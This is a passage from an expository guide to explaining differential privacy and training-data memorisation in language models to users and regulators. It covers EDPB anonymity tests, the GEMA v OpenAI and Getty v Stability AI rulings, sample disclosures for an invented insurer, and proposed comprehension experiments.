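People may give up privacy when they see that it makes the output worse. *Investigating User Perspectives on Differentially Private Text Privatization* (2025) surveyed 721 users about software that rewrites a text with differential privacy before they share it. When the rewritten text was poor, users tended to choose less privacy. These users could see the damage, but someone talking to a privately trained chatbot has no unprotected version to compare it with, so they can't know about the loss of quality unless the company mentions it.

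For language models, part of the cost is more false statements. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, on Wikipedia articles written after its original training data ended. They then asked it to write those articles and checked the share of correct claims:

| Fine-tuning on the new articles | Articles on AI | Science articles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.9% | 52.1% |
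| Without privacy | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| With ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| With ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |

Making fine-tuning private removed most of the model's gain. For the articles on AI, the gain fell from 4.8 percentage points to 0.9 at ε = 16, and at ε = 8 the model did slightly worse than with no fine-tuning, though that may be chance. Private fine-tuning didn't damage what the model already knew, but private pretraining has a broader effect, as VaultGemma's lower scores showed.

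The automated checker often disagreed with human judges about whether the source supported a claim, but the humans also found more errors with private training. In the privately trained model's better articles, they judged 43% of claims correct, compared with 51% without privacy. Training the models to admit uncertainty might reduce the problem in a finished product, but Ramesh and colleagues did not try it.

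Contributors might also want to know that a guarantee covering everything a person typed limits how much that person can teach the model. The model learns mainly from what many people's chats have in common, so someone who shares their chats to correct a mistake that nobody else has noticed will probably have no effect.

### A text for someone who can choose

The company and the numbers in this example are invented. The company has 20 million accounts. Its guarantee covers everything typed from one account, with ε = 2 and a δ of 1 in 100 million.

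> May we train our next model on your chats? You can say no, and the chatbot will work just as well for you. If you say yes, someone who uses the new model might learn something about you. Suppose that person has one guess at a private fact about you. Training involves chance, so it could produce many possible models, and we will release only one. The guess would be right with 1 out of 100 possible models if you say no, and with at most 8 out of 100 if you say yes. Facts that are harder to guess are safer. For a random nine-digit account number, the chance stays below 1 in 10 million. These numbers are for this one model. We protect you by adding random noise during training, so the model learns mostly from what many people's chats have in common. The noise also makes it get uncommon facts wrong more often. In our tests, 42 out of 100 of its statements on specialist topics were correct, compared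 with 50 out of 100 without the noise. This protection does not stop our staff, a hacker or a court from seeing your stored chats, and it does not cover what other people type about you. It is also separate from Memory, the notes the chatbot keeps to personalise your chats. If you change your mind, we will leave your chats out of later models, but we cannot take them out of a model we have already trained.

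The explanation starts with the two frequencies because the decision to contribute changes them. One sentence near the end describes the method, for readers who won't trust a promise without some idea of how it works. The explanation also includes accuracy figures, which one person's choice doesn't affect, to help a would-be contributor judge how useful the model will be.

The weakest point of the explanation is the starting chance of 1 in 100, which the company chose. For a fact with ten equally likely answers, the two frequencies would be 10 and 74 in 100. For a yes-or-no fact that a stranger would guess right half the time, they would be 50 and 94 in 100. A company whose users discuss their health should show this last pair, even though it looks much worse. Calculating the ceiling from the full description of the noise would probably lower it considerably without misleading users.

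Here is a bad version of the same text:

> We use differential privacy (ε = 2), the gold standard in data protection. It adds noise that blurs your chats so that our AI can't memorise anything about you. If you say yes, you'll help us build a better assistant for everyone.

"Gold standard" leads people to expect protection from hackers, which this guarantee doesn't provide. "Can't remember anything" is false at ε = 2 and may lead users to confuse the guarantee with the memory feature. Few users will know what ε means, and even a specialist can't interpret it without the privacy unit. The last sentence is a request for help that doesn't mention the loss of accuracy. This version might well persuade more people to say yes, which is one reason Smart and colleagues warn against judging an explanation by how many people agree to share.

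### A text for someone told only an extraction rate

This developer is also invented. It trained its model on web pages without differential privacy and ran the usual test, with a matched comparison.

> This model can sometimes repeat text from its training data. We took 10,000 passages from web pages in that data, gave the model about 25 words from each, and checked whether it wrote the next 25 or so exactly as in the original. It did this for 40 of them, and for 2 of 10,000 similar passages it had never seen. These numbers count passages, not how often you will get copied text, which we have not measured. Copying is more likely if you paste in the start of an existing text, or if the text appears in many places, as famous books and computer code do. We did not count near-copies. If you plan to publish something the model wrote, you can check it first by searching for a few of its most distinctive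 phrases. We did not test for any particular person's details, but if you are worried about a page that mentions you, you can send it to us and we will test it. This test did not involve your chats, and you can choose in Settings whether we train on them.

This text compares the results for training passages and unseen passages, rather than for sharing and not sharing, because the reader has no decision to make about sharing the web pages. It leaves out an icon array because only four of 1,000 symbols would be coloured for the training passages and none for the unseen ones. It also gives each kind of reader something to do, since a number alone won't help a writer worried about copying or a person worried about a web page. The text should offer to test a page only if the developer will do it.

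The bad version is shorter and looks more precise:

> Our model has a memorisation rate of just 0.4%. That means 99.6% of what it writes is original, and your data stays private.

The 0.4% is correct, but it is the share of tested passages that the model completed word for word. Nobody measured how much of the model's writing is original, and subtracting 0.4% from 100% doesn't give that share. "Just" makes the amount sound small, although 0.4% of a billion passages is four million. "Your data" is wrong because the test used web pages, not chats. A reader who confuses memorisation with the memory feature could conclude that the chatbot forgets 99.6% of what they tell it.

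## Writing the statement for regulators

A regulator has to settle a legal question, and no ε or extraction rate is enough to settle it alone. A data protection authority may need to decide whether a trained model still contains personal data, and a copyright court whether it contains a particular song. A developer can face both questions, and a figure that helps with the first may be worthless for the second. The developer should therefore begin by naming the question its figures are meant to help answer.

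### When a model counts as anonymous

European data protection law doesn't apply to anonymous information, so a company that can show its model to be anonymous has far fewer duties when it stores, sells or runs that model. The national authorities act together through the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), and their test appears in the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). Two likelihoods must both be insignificant for any person whose data trained the model:

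- that someone extracts personal data about them directly from the model, including by methods that succeed only some of the time
- that someone obtains such data by querying the model, on purpose or by accident

The authority has to consider "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the company or anyone else. Those means depend on the training data, who can get access to the model, what else an attacker could find out, the cost and time, and the available technology. The EDPB does not set a numerical threshold for "insignificant".

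| Part of the test | Evidence that bears on it | What the evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Direct extraction | ε with a justified baseline, and attacks with full access to the model | ε limits a ratio, and tests cover only the attacks tried |
| Queries, on purpose or by accident | Copying rates for ordinary inputs, and tests of output filters | A filter does nothing against someone who has the model itself |
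| Any person | A guarantee for each person, and tests on the most exposed records | An average rate can hide a few people whose details always leak |
| Means reasonably likely to be used | The number of attempts needed, the access assumed and the date | Attacks get better and cheaper |

The words "any person" matter most when choosing a figure. A formal guarantee whose privacy unit is the person fits that wording, because it holds for everyone in the data, including people with very unusual records. But the test concerns the likelihood of disclosure, so the company still has to justify a baseline.

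The EDPB lists techniques such as differential privacy among the things authorities should check for, but considers no single item on the list conclusive. It treats a passed test as evidence only that the model resists the attacks tested. It allows less testing for a model that only employees can use than for one open to the public. If an authority can't confirm from the company's documents that its measures worked, it may find that the company has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance.

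Data protection authorities have disagreed about whether a language model itself contains personal data. In a discussion paper of July 2024, the Hamburg authority argued that it doesn't, because its tokens and parameters carry no information about an identifiable person. On that view the law covers a system's inputs and outputs, and nobody needs a memorisation figure to settle the model's legal status. Five months later the EDPB disagreed, holding that personal data can remain "absorbed" in the parameters. The French authority, the CNIL, followed the EDPB's approach in its 2025 guidance, and expects a company that claims its model is anonymous to attack the model and document the results.

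NIST's guidelines on evaluating differential privacy are voluntary and set no pass mark. They present a guarantee as a pyramid, with ε and the privacy unit at the top. The guarantee also depends on the layers below, which include the correctness of the software, the security of the raw data and the way the organisation collected it. An authority that receives only an ε therefore has too little information to judge the guarantee.

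### Copyright courts ask about particular works

In November 2025, courts in Munich and London reached opposite conclusions about whether an AI model contained copies of the works it was trained on.

GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers in Germany, sued OpenAI over nine song lyrics. According to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*, prompts as simple as asking for a named song's text were enough to reproduce the lyrics. Both sides agreed that OpenAI had trained on them, and the court ruled out coincidence because the texts were too long and complex. Drawing on computer science research, the court concluded that the model's parameters contained the lyrics in a form that counted as a copy. GEMA did not have to show where in the model the lyrics were.

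OpenAI also relied on an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. According to Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*, the court rejected this argument because a memorised text stays in the trained model and serves no further analysis. The judgment is not final. The Swiss law firm MME (2026) reports that OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, and Hogan Lovells' case tracker entry *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the appeal as pending.

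OpenAI could have published an extraction rate of 1 in 10,000 for the whole model and still lost, because the case concerned nine texts that the model did reproduce. An ε for each training sequence would have been no better a defence, because the lyrics of a well-known song appear on many web pages and each page counts as a separate unit.

Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over the image generator Stable Diffusion. Tobitt (2025) reports that Getty withdrew a key part of its case during the trial, admitting it had no evidence that the model was trained in the UK. Getty was left arguing that the model itself was an "infringing copy", which would make importing it into the UK unlawful. The judge accepted that something intangible, such as software, could be an infringing copy, but only if it contained a copy of the work. *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty*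 (Sookman, 2025) quotes the finding that the parameters "have never contained or stored an infringing copy". The developers had copied the images to train the model, but that did not make the model an infringing copy.

In December 2025, the judge gave Getty permission to appeal because the point could have "far-reaching ramifications for AI models" and for software more generally, as quoted by Tobitt. The appeal was due before the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* (2026).

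The two cases involved different models, evidence and laws, so each court could be right on its own facts, but the courts still disagree about what it takes for a model to contain a work. On the technical point, Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, agree with the Munich court that a model's parameters encode any text it has memorised, even though they look nothing like a file and nobody can locate the text in them. American courts haven't yet decided the legal question. Lemley and Cooper expect them to take a functional approach and find that a model contains a copy only if the work is straightforward to extract. They consider this the most likely outcome under current law but an unsatisfying policy. The article discloses that Lemley has represented AI companies in several copyright cases.

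Under a functional test, the share of a work that someone can extract with realistic effort matters more than the share the model has memorised. For *The Da Vinci Code*, the relevant figure would be 12.3% rather than 68.5%. Averages over many works are of little use to a court because results can differ widely between works. Lemley and Cooper report that Llama 3.1 70B, given a short piece of the opening of the first *Harry Potter* book, produced a nearly exact copy of the entire book. The same procedure recovered nothing of Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*, which was also in the training data.

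The EU's highest court may not soon settle when a model contains a copy. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that the Munich court expected a Hungarian case, brought by a publisher against Google, to clarify the law. But the *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), which advises the judges without binding them, treats the questions about training as hypothetical and therefore inadmissible, because nothing indicates that Google trained its models on the publisher's articles. If the judges agree, they can decide the case without answering the question about copies.

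### Evidence stretched in both directions

In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues warn that people who cite extraction research in lawsuits don't always check whether a study used a valid procedure, or whether their own claim goes further than the evidence. They hope matched comparisons will help courts assess expert testimony.

Two months later, *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) gave a detailed example. People considering lawsuits had asked about *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, a paper which reports that fine-tuned models can reproduce up to 85–90% of a copyrighted book. The paper split each book into excerpts of a few hundred words and had an AI model summarise each excerpt at about half its length. It then asked a fine-tuned model 100 times to write each excerpt from its summary, and counted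 every run of five or more words that matched any part of the book.

A book with 300 excerpts yields 30,000 outputs under this procedure, or about 100 times as much text as the book. With so much text, many short phrases will match by chance. Cooper points out that researchers normally require a match of at least 50 tokens, roughly 37 words, and that a detailed summary can reveal the wording the model is supposed to recall. The paper doesn't compare these results with books the model never saw, so nobody can tell how much of the 85–90% is memorisation. Cooper accepts that the paper also found genuine copied passages, some hundreds of words long, and thinks it plausible that fine-tuning could expose a great deal of memorised text.

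People also read too much into low figures. TechnoLlama's *Persistence of memorization*, a blog post on copyright law, plays down memorisation partly because one study found it in less than 1% of cases. Readers can infer as little about any one book from that average as from the extraction rates in model reports. The same post mentions that Nicholas Carlini, whose papers both sides cite, has explained in an article why his privacy research should not be used in copyright disputes.

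Cooper separates three claims that people often merge: that a model has memorised a text, that someone can extract it, and that the extracted text could replace the original in the market. Evidence for one doesn't establish the next. A developer should state in its disclosure which of the three its figure concerns, which will rarely be market replacement.

### One training run, several values of epsilon

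Formal guarantees leave some room for choosing a flattering figure as well. Suppose an insurer fine-tunes a language model on letters from 2 million policyholders and adds noise during training. Gomez and colleagues showed that a single number, μ, describes most such runs almost exactly, and here μ is 0.5. The insurer could truthfully publish any of these pairs:

| ε | δ |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7 in 1,000 |
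| 1.5 | 4 in 10,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 2.5 | 1 in 10 million |

All four pairs of ε and δ describe the same model with the same protection. A company can report a smaller ε just by choosing a larger δ, and most readers ignore δ. With 2 million policyholders, δ should be below 1 in 2 million, so only the last pair is acceptable.

A trade-off curve removes this choice. It describes an attacker who tries to tell whether a given person's letters were in the training data. For every rate α at which the attacker wrongly names absent people, the curve gives the lowest possible rate of missing people who were present. When μ describes the run, that miss rate is

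Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − μ)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. At μ = 0, the miss rate is 1 − α, which is what blind guessing achieves. For the insurer's model:

| People wrongly named | Most people correctly named, from μ = 0.5 | The same limit from ε = 2.5 and δ alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.8 in 1,000 | 12.2 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 3.4 in 100 | 12.2 in 100 |
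| 10 in 100 | 22 in 100 | 93 in 100 |

The table also applies to secrets. If the left-hand column is the chance of guessing a fact without the person's letters, the middle column is the maximum chance with them. If the developer publishes μ, or the whole curve where μ fits badly, the regulator doesn't have to assume the right-hand column, so publishing is in the developer's interest too.

### A disclosure for an invented model

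The disclosure below adapts the specialists' label to a language model. Dibia and colleagues conclude from the legal literature that compliance depends both on the details of the guarantee and on context beyond it, so the disclosure has lines for each. The example uses invented figures and an invented insurer, which wants to offer the model to policyholders as a chatbot and give a copy to a contractor.

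| Line | The insurer's entry |
|---|---|
| Type of claim | A formal guarantee for our fine-tuning, and test results for the finished model. We do not claim that the whole model is anonymous. |
| Data covered | Letters and emails from 2 million policyholders. The guarantee does not cover the web text on which another company pretrained the model. |
| Privacy unit | Everything sent from one policyholder's account. |
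| Repeats | We removed exact duplicates within each account. If several policyholders sent the same text, it counts once for each of them. |
| Strength | ε = 2.5 and δ = 1 in 10 million, for adding or removing one account. μ = 0.5. |
| Test set | Test A: 20,000 passages from 20,000 policyholders chosen at random. Test B: the eight-digit policy numbers of 3,000 policyholders chosen at random. |
| Attempts | Test A: the single most probable output for each passage. Test B: 1,000 outputs for each number, at the chatbot's usual settings. Both used the preceding text as the prompt. |
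| Matched comparison | Test A: 20,000 passages from policyholders whom we left out of training at random. Test B: none. |
| Results | Test A: 14 exact copies of 50 tokens, against 12 in the comparison. Test B: no policy numbers. |
| Access assumed | The guarantee holds against someone who has the model itself. We ran both tests without output filters. |
| Date | We trained the model in March 2026 and tested it ourselves in June 2026. We will test again after any further training, and at least once a year. |
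| Not covered | Guesses about people based on what users type, leaks of prompts, chats or retrieved documents, and false statements about people. |

Leaving randomly chosen policyholders out of training gives the insurer better controls than most researchers can find, because the policyholders left out differ from those included only by chance. A developer has to plan for this before training starts.

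### How a regulator would question it

The first question is what type of claim the statement makes, because that determines how much the rest has to prove. The insurer was right not to claim anonymity, because the EDPB's test protects everyone whose data trained the model, including people who appear in the web text used for pretraining, and the disclosure states no limit on what the model reveals about them. The regulator would ask what the insurer knows about that text. Under the EDPB's opinion, a company that deploys someone else's model should assess whether the developer processed personal data unlawfully, for instance by checking where the data came from and whether a court or authority has found an infringement.

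The regulator would ask how the privacy unit treats people who never wrote a letter. A policyholder's claim may describe another driver's injuries, and those details then belong to the policyholder's unit. If five people in one accident all write about the same driver, the driver's details appear in five units. Repeats multiply μ as they do ε, so five accounts raise μ from 0.5 to 2.5. If someone had a 1 in 100 chance of guessing a fact without the model, the model could then raise that chance to at most 57 in 100, compared with 3.4 in 100 for a single account. The insurer's removal of duplicates wouldn't help, because the five letters use different words.

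Regulators may ask about the proof behind the strength line, including who checked the calculation, whether the training software drew batches at random as the calculation assumes, and whether the insurer has released other models trained on the same letters. If it released a second model with the same noise, μ would rise from 0.5 for one model to the square root of 0.5² + 0.5², or about 0.71, for the pair.

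The regulator would then ask how many policyholders the tests could have missed. The model revealed none of the 3,000 policy numbers tested, which gives 95% confidence that it would reveal no more than about 1 in 1,000 under the same test, or 2,000 of the 2 million policyholders. In Test A, the difference between 14 and 12 copies could easily be chance, but it is also compatible with about 12 extra copies per 20,000, or 1,200 across all policyholders. Samples of this size cannot show that disclosure is insignificant for every person.

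The guarantee works better here because it also covers people outside the sample. If policy numbers are random, an attacker with 1,000 guesses at an eight-digit number has a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting it right without the letters. With the letters, the curve limits that chance to about 8.3 in 100,000 for every policyholder whose number appears only in their own account. The regulator would ask how the insurer generates its policy numbers. If six of the eight digits are a date of birth, which an attacker may know, a single guess already has a 1 in 100 chance without the letters, and the limit with them is 3.4 in 100.

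Both tests look only for exact text, which is too narrow for data protection. The model could reveal that a policyholder has epilepsy without repeating any of their sentences. The EDPB lists several other kinds of attack that a developer could test, including membership inference and attempts to infer a person's attributes, but the insurer tested none of them. Its guarantee limits all these attacks as far as they depend on one account, so the missing tests matter most for facts that appear in several accounts and for the pretraining data.

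The missing comparison for test B doesn't matter while the result is zero, because the model produced no numbers that predictability could explain. If a later test found some, it would need the comparison.

The regulator would want to know who can obtain a copy of the model. The insurer is right to make pessimistic assumptions, because a contractor with a copy can remove any filter and make as many attempts as it likes. Test B's 1,000 attempts per number may therefore be too few. If a number has a 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing in each attempt, test B would miss it about 90% of the time, but a contractor who made 30,000 attempts would probably find it.

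The date line shows that the insurer tested its own model, and the EDPB wants authorities to know who ran the tests, when and how. A regulator could ask for an outside tester or for the means to repeat the tests. It could also ask which attacks researchers have published since June 2026. New attacks don't invalidate the proof, but the baselines can go out of date, because a data breach elsewhere can make a secret much easier to guess.

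### Harms that no memorisation figure covers

The last line of the disclosure may matter more to policyholders than all the others. A model can infer a user's illness from their messages, even if the training data contained nothing about that user. Neither an extraction test nor an ε for training covers this, because the information comes from the messages.

False statements are another gap. The EDPB counts inaccurate information about a person as personal data if someone can get it from the model. If the chatbot wrongly tells a caller that a named policyholder committed fraud, it has memorised nothing and would pass a test for copied text. The added noise may make such errors more likely.

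Text can also reach users without passing through the model's parameters, because many chatbots retrieve documents and add them to the prompt before answering. If the insurer's chatbot retrieves the wrong customer's file, it will repeat the contents accurately, however small ε is. The Hungarian case against Google is mainly about retrieval. *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), a press release from the EU's Court of Justice, summarises the Advocate General's view that a chatbot which retrieves and reuses press articles may infringe publishers' rights in some circumstances. A memorisation figure for the model would not show whether such retrieval infringes those rights.

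The regulator needs different evidence for each of these harms, such as access controls, records of what the system retrieved, and a way for people to correct false statements. The disclosure should name the harms and point to that evidence, because a bare list of exclusions could read as though nobody were responsible for the harms.

### The case for and against one headline number

A single number would help an authority that supervises hundreds of companies decide which models to examine first, since few of its staff will read twelve lines for each. People also remember one number and can compare it with last year's. If the authority fixed the definition, companies could no longer choose the most flattering figure. For fine-tuning on customer records, μ with the person as the privacy unit would be a reasonable candidate, because it doesn't depend on a choice of δ and companies usually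 know which records belong to whom.

But the insurer already has at least five true figures it could publish: an ε of 2.5, a μ of 0.5, an extraction rate of 0.07%, a rate of 0.01% after subtracting the comparison rate, or a count of zero leaked policy numbers. The web text from pretraining doesn't affect ε or μ, and it doesn't show up in the count of leaked policy numbers. For a model trained mainly on web pages, there is no per-person μ, so a common scale based on μ would leave out most of the models that regulators worry about.

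People also quote numbers without their conditions. Lemley and Cooper give the example of a study that estimated that small models could memorise 3.6 bits per parameter in a special experimental set-up. A news report presented this as a finding about language models in general. They also mention estimates that models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of their training data, a range that reflects differences in the tests and models as much as anything else.

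The case against is stronger for now, because nobody has settled the definitions needed to make one number comparable. A headline can still include a number if it also states the conditions that most affect what the number means. The insurer's headline might be: "If a stranger has a 1 in 100,000 chance of guessing a fact that appears only in your letters, our training can raise that to at most 9 in 100,000. This limit does not cover the web text our model learned from first." The regulator can then check the twelve lines to see where the 1 in 100,000 came from.

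## Testing the explanation before relying on it

Nobody has yet tested what a regulator understands from the insurer's headline, or what ordinary users understand from the two invented texts. All three follow advice from experiments on ε, but those experiments measured success in different ways, so anyone testing a new text has to choose a measure first.

### Which outcome should decide

| Outcome | What researchers ask | What can raise it without a better explanation |
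|---|---|---|
| Objective comprehension | True-or-false questions about the risk | Questions that repeat the text |
| Felt understanding | How confident people are that they understand the protection | General self-confidence |
| Enough information | Whether people feel they know enough to decide | Familiarity with the internet |
| Confidence | How sure people are about their decision | Having little to lose |
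| Trust | Whether people trust the organisation to protect their data | The organisation's reputation |
| Willingness to share | Whether people would hand over the data | A text that overstates the protection |

Objective comprehension should decide between texts, because it is the only one of the six measures that can show when a reader has misjudged the risk. Felt understanding is a poor substitute. In their survey about medical records, Smart and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.085 between how well people felt they understood and how many questions they got right (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Trust can also be higher where comprehension is lower. People in that survey rightly trusted local differential privacy more than central, but they got about one fewer of the five questions right when reading about the local kind.

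The other measures help diagnose problems with the explanation. If people answer correctly but say they need more information, the text probably omits something they care about. Confident wrong answers are more worrying than "I don't know", because a reader who is unsure may still ask somebody.

Companies already record whether people agree, but agreement shows very little about whether they understand. Ma, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows*, asked 293 parents to read the privacy policy of a children's learning app in one of six designs and then answer six questions, of which they had to get five right to pass. Even with the most successful design, which repeated the main points on timed slides, only 41.7% passed at the first attempt. In the designs that let people consent whatever their score, 97.3% of those who failed consented.

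Willingness to share has a worse fault, because it can reward a misleading text, as the sample reports in the workplace experiment showed.

Smart, Sood and Vaccaro (2022), in *Understanding Risks of Privacy Theater with Differential Privacy*, assumed that a good explanation should reduce sharing when the protection is poor. They asked people for their browsing history on 200 websites, and participants believed the request was real. At the weakest setting (ε = 920), the software would have falsified only about 2 of the 200 answers. The explanations still had little effect on sharing, and fewer than a quarter of participants changed their minds after reading about the protection. Many felt they had nothing to hide, or decided based on whether they trusted the researchers. A test based on willingness to share can therefore miss a good explanation.

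Willingness to share data is also an unstable measure. *People want data privacy but don't always know what they're getting* (Route Fifty, 2020), written by researchers about their own survey of Americans, reported that mentioning differential privacy roughly doubled people's willingness to share, whatever the wording. The survey of six public descriptions, published a year later, found no significant effect.

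A more useful test is whether people share less when the same text describes weaker protection. They did in the workplace experiment and in *To share or not to share*, where 311 laypeople refused more often as ε rose from 0.01 to 10. But sharing less doesn't prove that people understood the explanation. The 311 laypeople read only how often "data misuse" could occur and pressed a key to share or refuse, so they could respond to the number without knowing what it measured.

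### Inconsistent measures and narrow samples

In their 2025 review, Dibia and colleagues narrowed 757 candidate papers to 27 studies and found no common way of measuring understanding. Some researchers asked participants to reason about possible outcomes, while others inferred understanding from participants' willingness to share data. Every sample came from a developed Western country, and most studies of the public recruited participants through crowdwork platforms. Hardly any research covered parameters other than ε, such as the privacy unit.

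Nanayakkara and colleagues found that the icon array improved people's sense of understanding only relative to sample reports (odds ratio 1.52), and that text without the icon array did at least as well (1.68). The review imprecisely describes the icon array as an improvement over the other formats.

Dibia and colleagues recommend a validated set of standard multiple-choice questions on the parameters, the privacy budget and who handles the raw data, so that researchers can compare results across studies. They also want samples recruited from the community. Existing questionnaires can't replace the standard questions. In *PDPL Metric*, Lund, Brown and colleagues (2026) validated a 24-item scale on US university students, but it covers general matters such as concern about privacy and awareness of how to manage it. Someone could score highly on it and still think that a per-sequence guarantee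 covers everything they ever wrote.

### What is known about explaining memorisation

As of early December 2026, there still appears to be no controlled experiment on explaining memorisation or extraction to laypeople or officials. *Beyond PII* describes research on users of language-model chatbots as limited, and most of it consists of small interview studies or surveys in one country.

The nearest evidence comes from interviews with 19 chatbot users in *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2023). Only three brought up memorisation before the interviewers did. The interviewers explained the risk to the other 16. Most remained unconcerned, but four were surprised and became more worried, and three of those four said they might change what they shared.

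The readers who weren't worried had reasons of varying quality. Several had shared nothing they considered sensitive, which is a sensible reason. One wrongly assumed the model would "disassociate my specific identity" from whatever it memorised. Three found the risk too abstract, and two of these three couldn't see how their words might reach someone else because they believed the company used chats only to judge the quality of answers. Readers who aren't worried may therefore have understood the explanation or missed its point, and a test that measured only concern would not distinguish between the two.

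One of the three who raised the subject had seen a coding assistant fill in a classmate's school ID after the name. A single case can't show that examples work better than numbers, but an experiment could test whether they do, provided participants were also told how rare such leaks are.

Interviewers in *Comprehension from Chaos* (2022) described membership inference to laypeople as a company learning which records in a result were theirs. That study was about companies that compute on combined data, so it doesn't show how people understand a model that repeats text.

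### The missing experiment

The proposed experiment compares six texts about one invented model. Its developer trained it on web pages with a guarantee of ε = 2 per page and also ran an extraction test. Because all the texts describe the same model, the right answers are the same for every participant, including the control group.

| Group | What people read |
|---|---|
| Control | "We take steps to limit how much our model repeats from the web pages it learned from." |
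| Guarantee in odds | "Suppose someone has one guess at a fact that appears on a single page. The guess would be right with 1 out of 100 possible models trained without the page, and with at most 8 out of 100 trained with it." |
| Extraction rate | "We tested 1,000 passages from these pages, and the model repeated 30 of them." |
| Extraction rate with attempts | "We tested 1,000 passages from these pages and tried each one 100 times. The model repeated 30 of them at least once." |
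| Icon array | The text with attempts, plus a grid of 1,000 symbols with 30 coloured |
| Consequences label | A table of who could get what out of the model, and which leaks the developer does not limit |

The three extraction texts also give the result for unseen passages. Each text adds one element to the previous one, so a difference between neighbouring groups can be attributed to that element. All six texts end by saying that deleting a page does not change a trained model and that the chatbot's memory feature is separate from training.

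Everyone then answers the same questions:

| Question | Right answer | Mistake it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Could the model repeat a text that appears on many websites? | Yes | Thinking that a limit for one page covers every copy |
| Could a repeated text include the name of the person it describes? | Yes | Assuming that the model removes identities |
| Is someone who tries 1,000 times more likely to get a passage than someone who tries once? | Yes | Treating a rate as fixed |
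| Does the statement say how often ordinary users get copied text? | No | Reading a share of passages as a share of answers |
| If the owner deletes a page today, will the model lose what it learned from it? | No | Thinking that the model looks pages up |
| Does switching off the memory feature change what the model learned in training? | No | Confusing memory with training, as some people interviewed by Zhang and colleagues did |

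The main result would be the share of people who get at least five answers right. Someone who guessed yes or no at random would do this about 11% of the time. "I don't know" counts as wrong, but the researchers should report it separately from incorrect yes or no answers, and they should report results for each question. The consequences label may answer the first question outright, so if it does better only on that question, the result would show only that people can find a sentence and repeat it.

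People should be able to reread the text while answering, as they could in the workplace experiment. Ma and colleagues didn't let people see the policy while answering, which tests memory as well as understanding. They also told people who failed which answers were wrong before a second attempt, and 66.4% then improved their score. Telling people which of their yes-or-no answers were wrong would reveal the correct ones, so a second attempt needs new questions.

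### How many people it needs

Suppose 50% of one group pass and the researchers want to be able to detect a rise to 60%. With a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the power), each group needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 384

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. A slightly more exact formula gives 388, so 390 people per group is a sensible target, or 2,340 for all six. Detecting a rise of only 5 points would take about four times as many.

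Comparing five texts with the control also carries roughly a one in five risk of at least one false alarm. Using a 1% significance level for each comparison deals with this but raises the required sample to about 580 per group, or nearly 3,500 people in total. Ma and colleagues had about 49 per design, enough to reliably detect a rise from 50% only if it reaches about 77%. Unsurprisingly, their two best designs did not significantly beat plain text after a correction for multiple comparisons.

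Some participants should come from outside online panels, and the sample should include enough older and less numerate people to report their results separately. Before the main study, Nanayakkara and colleagues asked 12 people to think aloud while completing the questionnaire, and rewrote parts of it as a result. A developer that can't afford 3,500 participants can still run think-aloud sessions, then test its own text on 100 readers. If 60 of them pass, the share of all readers who would pass is probably between 50% and 69%. A test of this size won't establish which format is best, but it will expose a text that most people misread.

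### A separate task for regulators

Regulators have to judge a claim, so a quiz about the model would miss much of their work. In this task, each official reads six disclosures and accepts, rejects or queries the main claim in each. To accept means that the evidence supports the claim, and has nothing to do with whether the model is lawful. Three of the claims might be:

| Claim | Right response | Reason |
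|---|---|---|
| "We tested one passage from each of 10,000 random pages and found no exact copies. With 95% confidence, the rate for such passages under this test is at most about 3 in 10,000." | Accept | The limit follows from the test and goes no further |
| "ε = 2 for each sequence, so training on a person's data makes any output at most 7.4 times as likely." | Reject | One person's data can fill many sequences |
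| "Our extraction rate is 0.1%." | Query | The disclosure doesn't describe the texts, the attempts or what counts as a match |

Officials also give a reason for each response, and a right response for a wrong reason doesn't count. The set needs to include sound claims because an official who queries every claim will never accept a false one, but will waste a lot of time. Half of the officials could read each disclosure in the insurer's twelve-line format, and the other half could read the same facts in ordinary paragraphs.

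Few people do this job, so the study would be small. Eighty officials would make 480 judgements, but one person's judgements tend to resemble each other. If the correlation between them is 0.2, the 480 judgements carry about as much information as 240 independent ones, which is enough to detect a difference of about 18 percentage points between the two formats. Detecting smaller differences would require several authorities to take part.

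### When a published figure goes out of date

A tested explanation can still become wrong if the number in it becomes wrong. New attacks cannot break a formal guarantee whose proof and implementation are correct, and *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (2025) treats this robustness as desirable in any measure of privacy.

Measured figures have no such protection. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) found that a model's risk of memorising a secret planted in its fine-tuning data depends greatly on the surrounding text, and warns that a low extraction risk under one test does not establish a low risk under another. An earlier study had found that diffusion language models leak less than ordinary models of similar size when the tester supplies the beginning of a text. Diffusion models can also fill gaps in the middle of a text, and *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language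 Models via Infilling* (2026) revisits the comparison with tests that use this ability.

A developer should run a new test when any of these happens:

- Researchers publish an attack that works on similar models. Luo and colleagues cite one that got past the safeguards of commercial systems and extracted training text at scale.
- The developer trains the model further, changes its randomness settings or filters, or releases its parameters.
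- The product launches in another language. Among similar languages, Luo and colleagues report, models tend to memorise more text in those with less training data.
- Someone reports copied text or personal details that the published figure makes unlikely.
- A year has passed since the last test.

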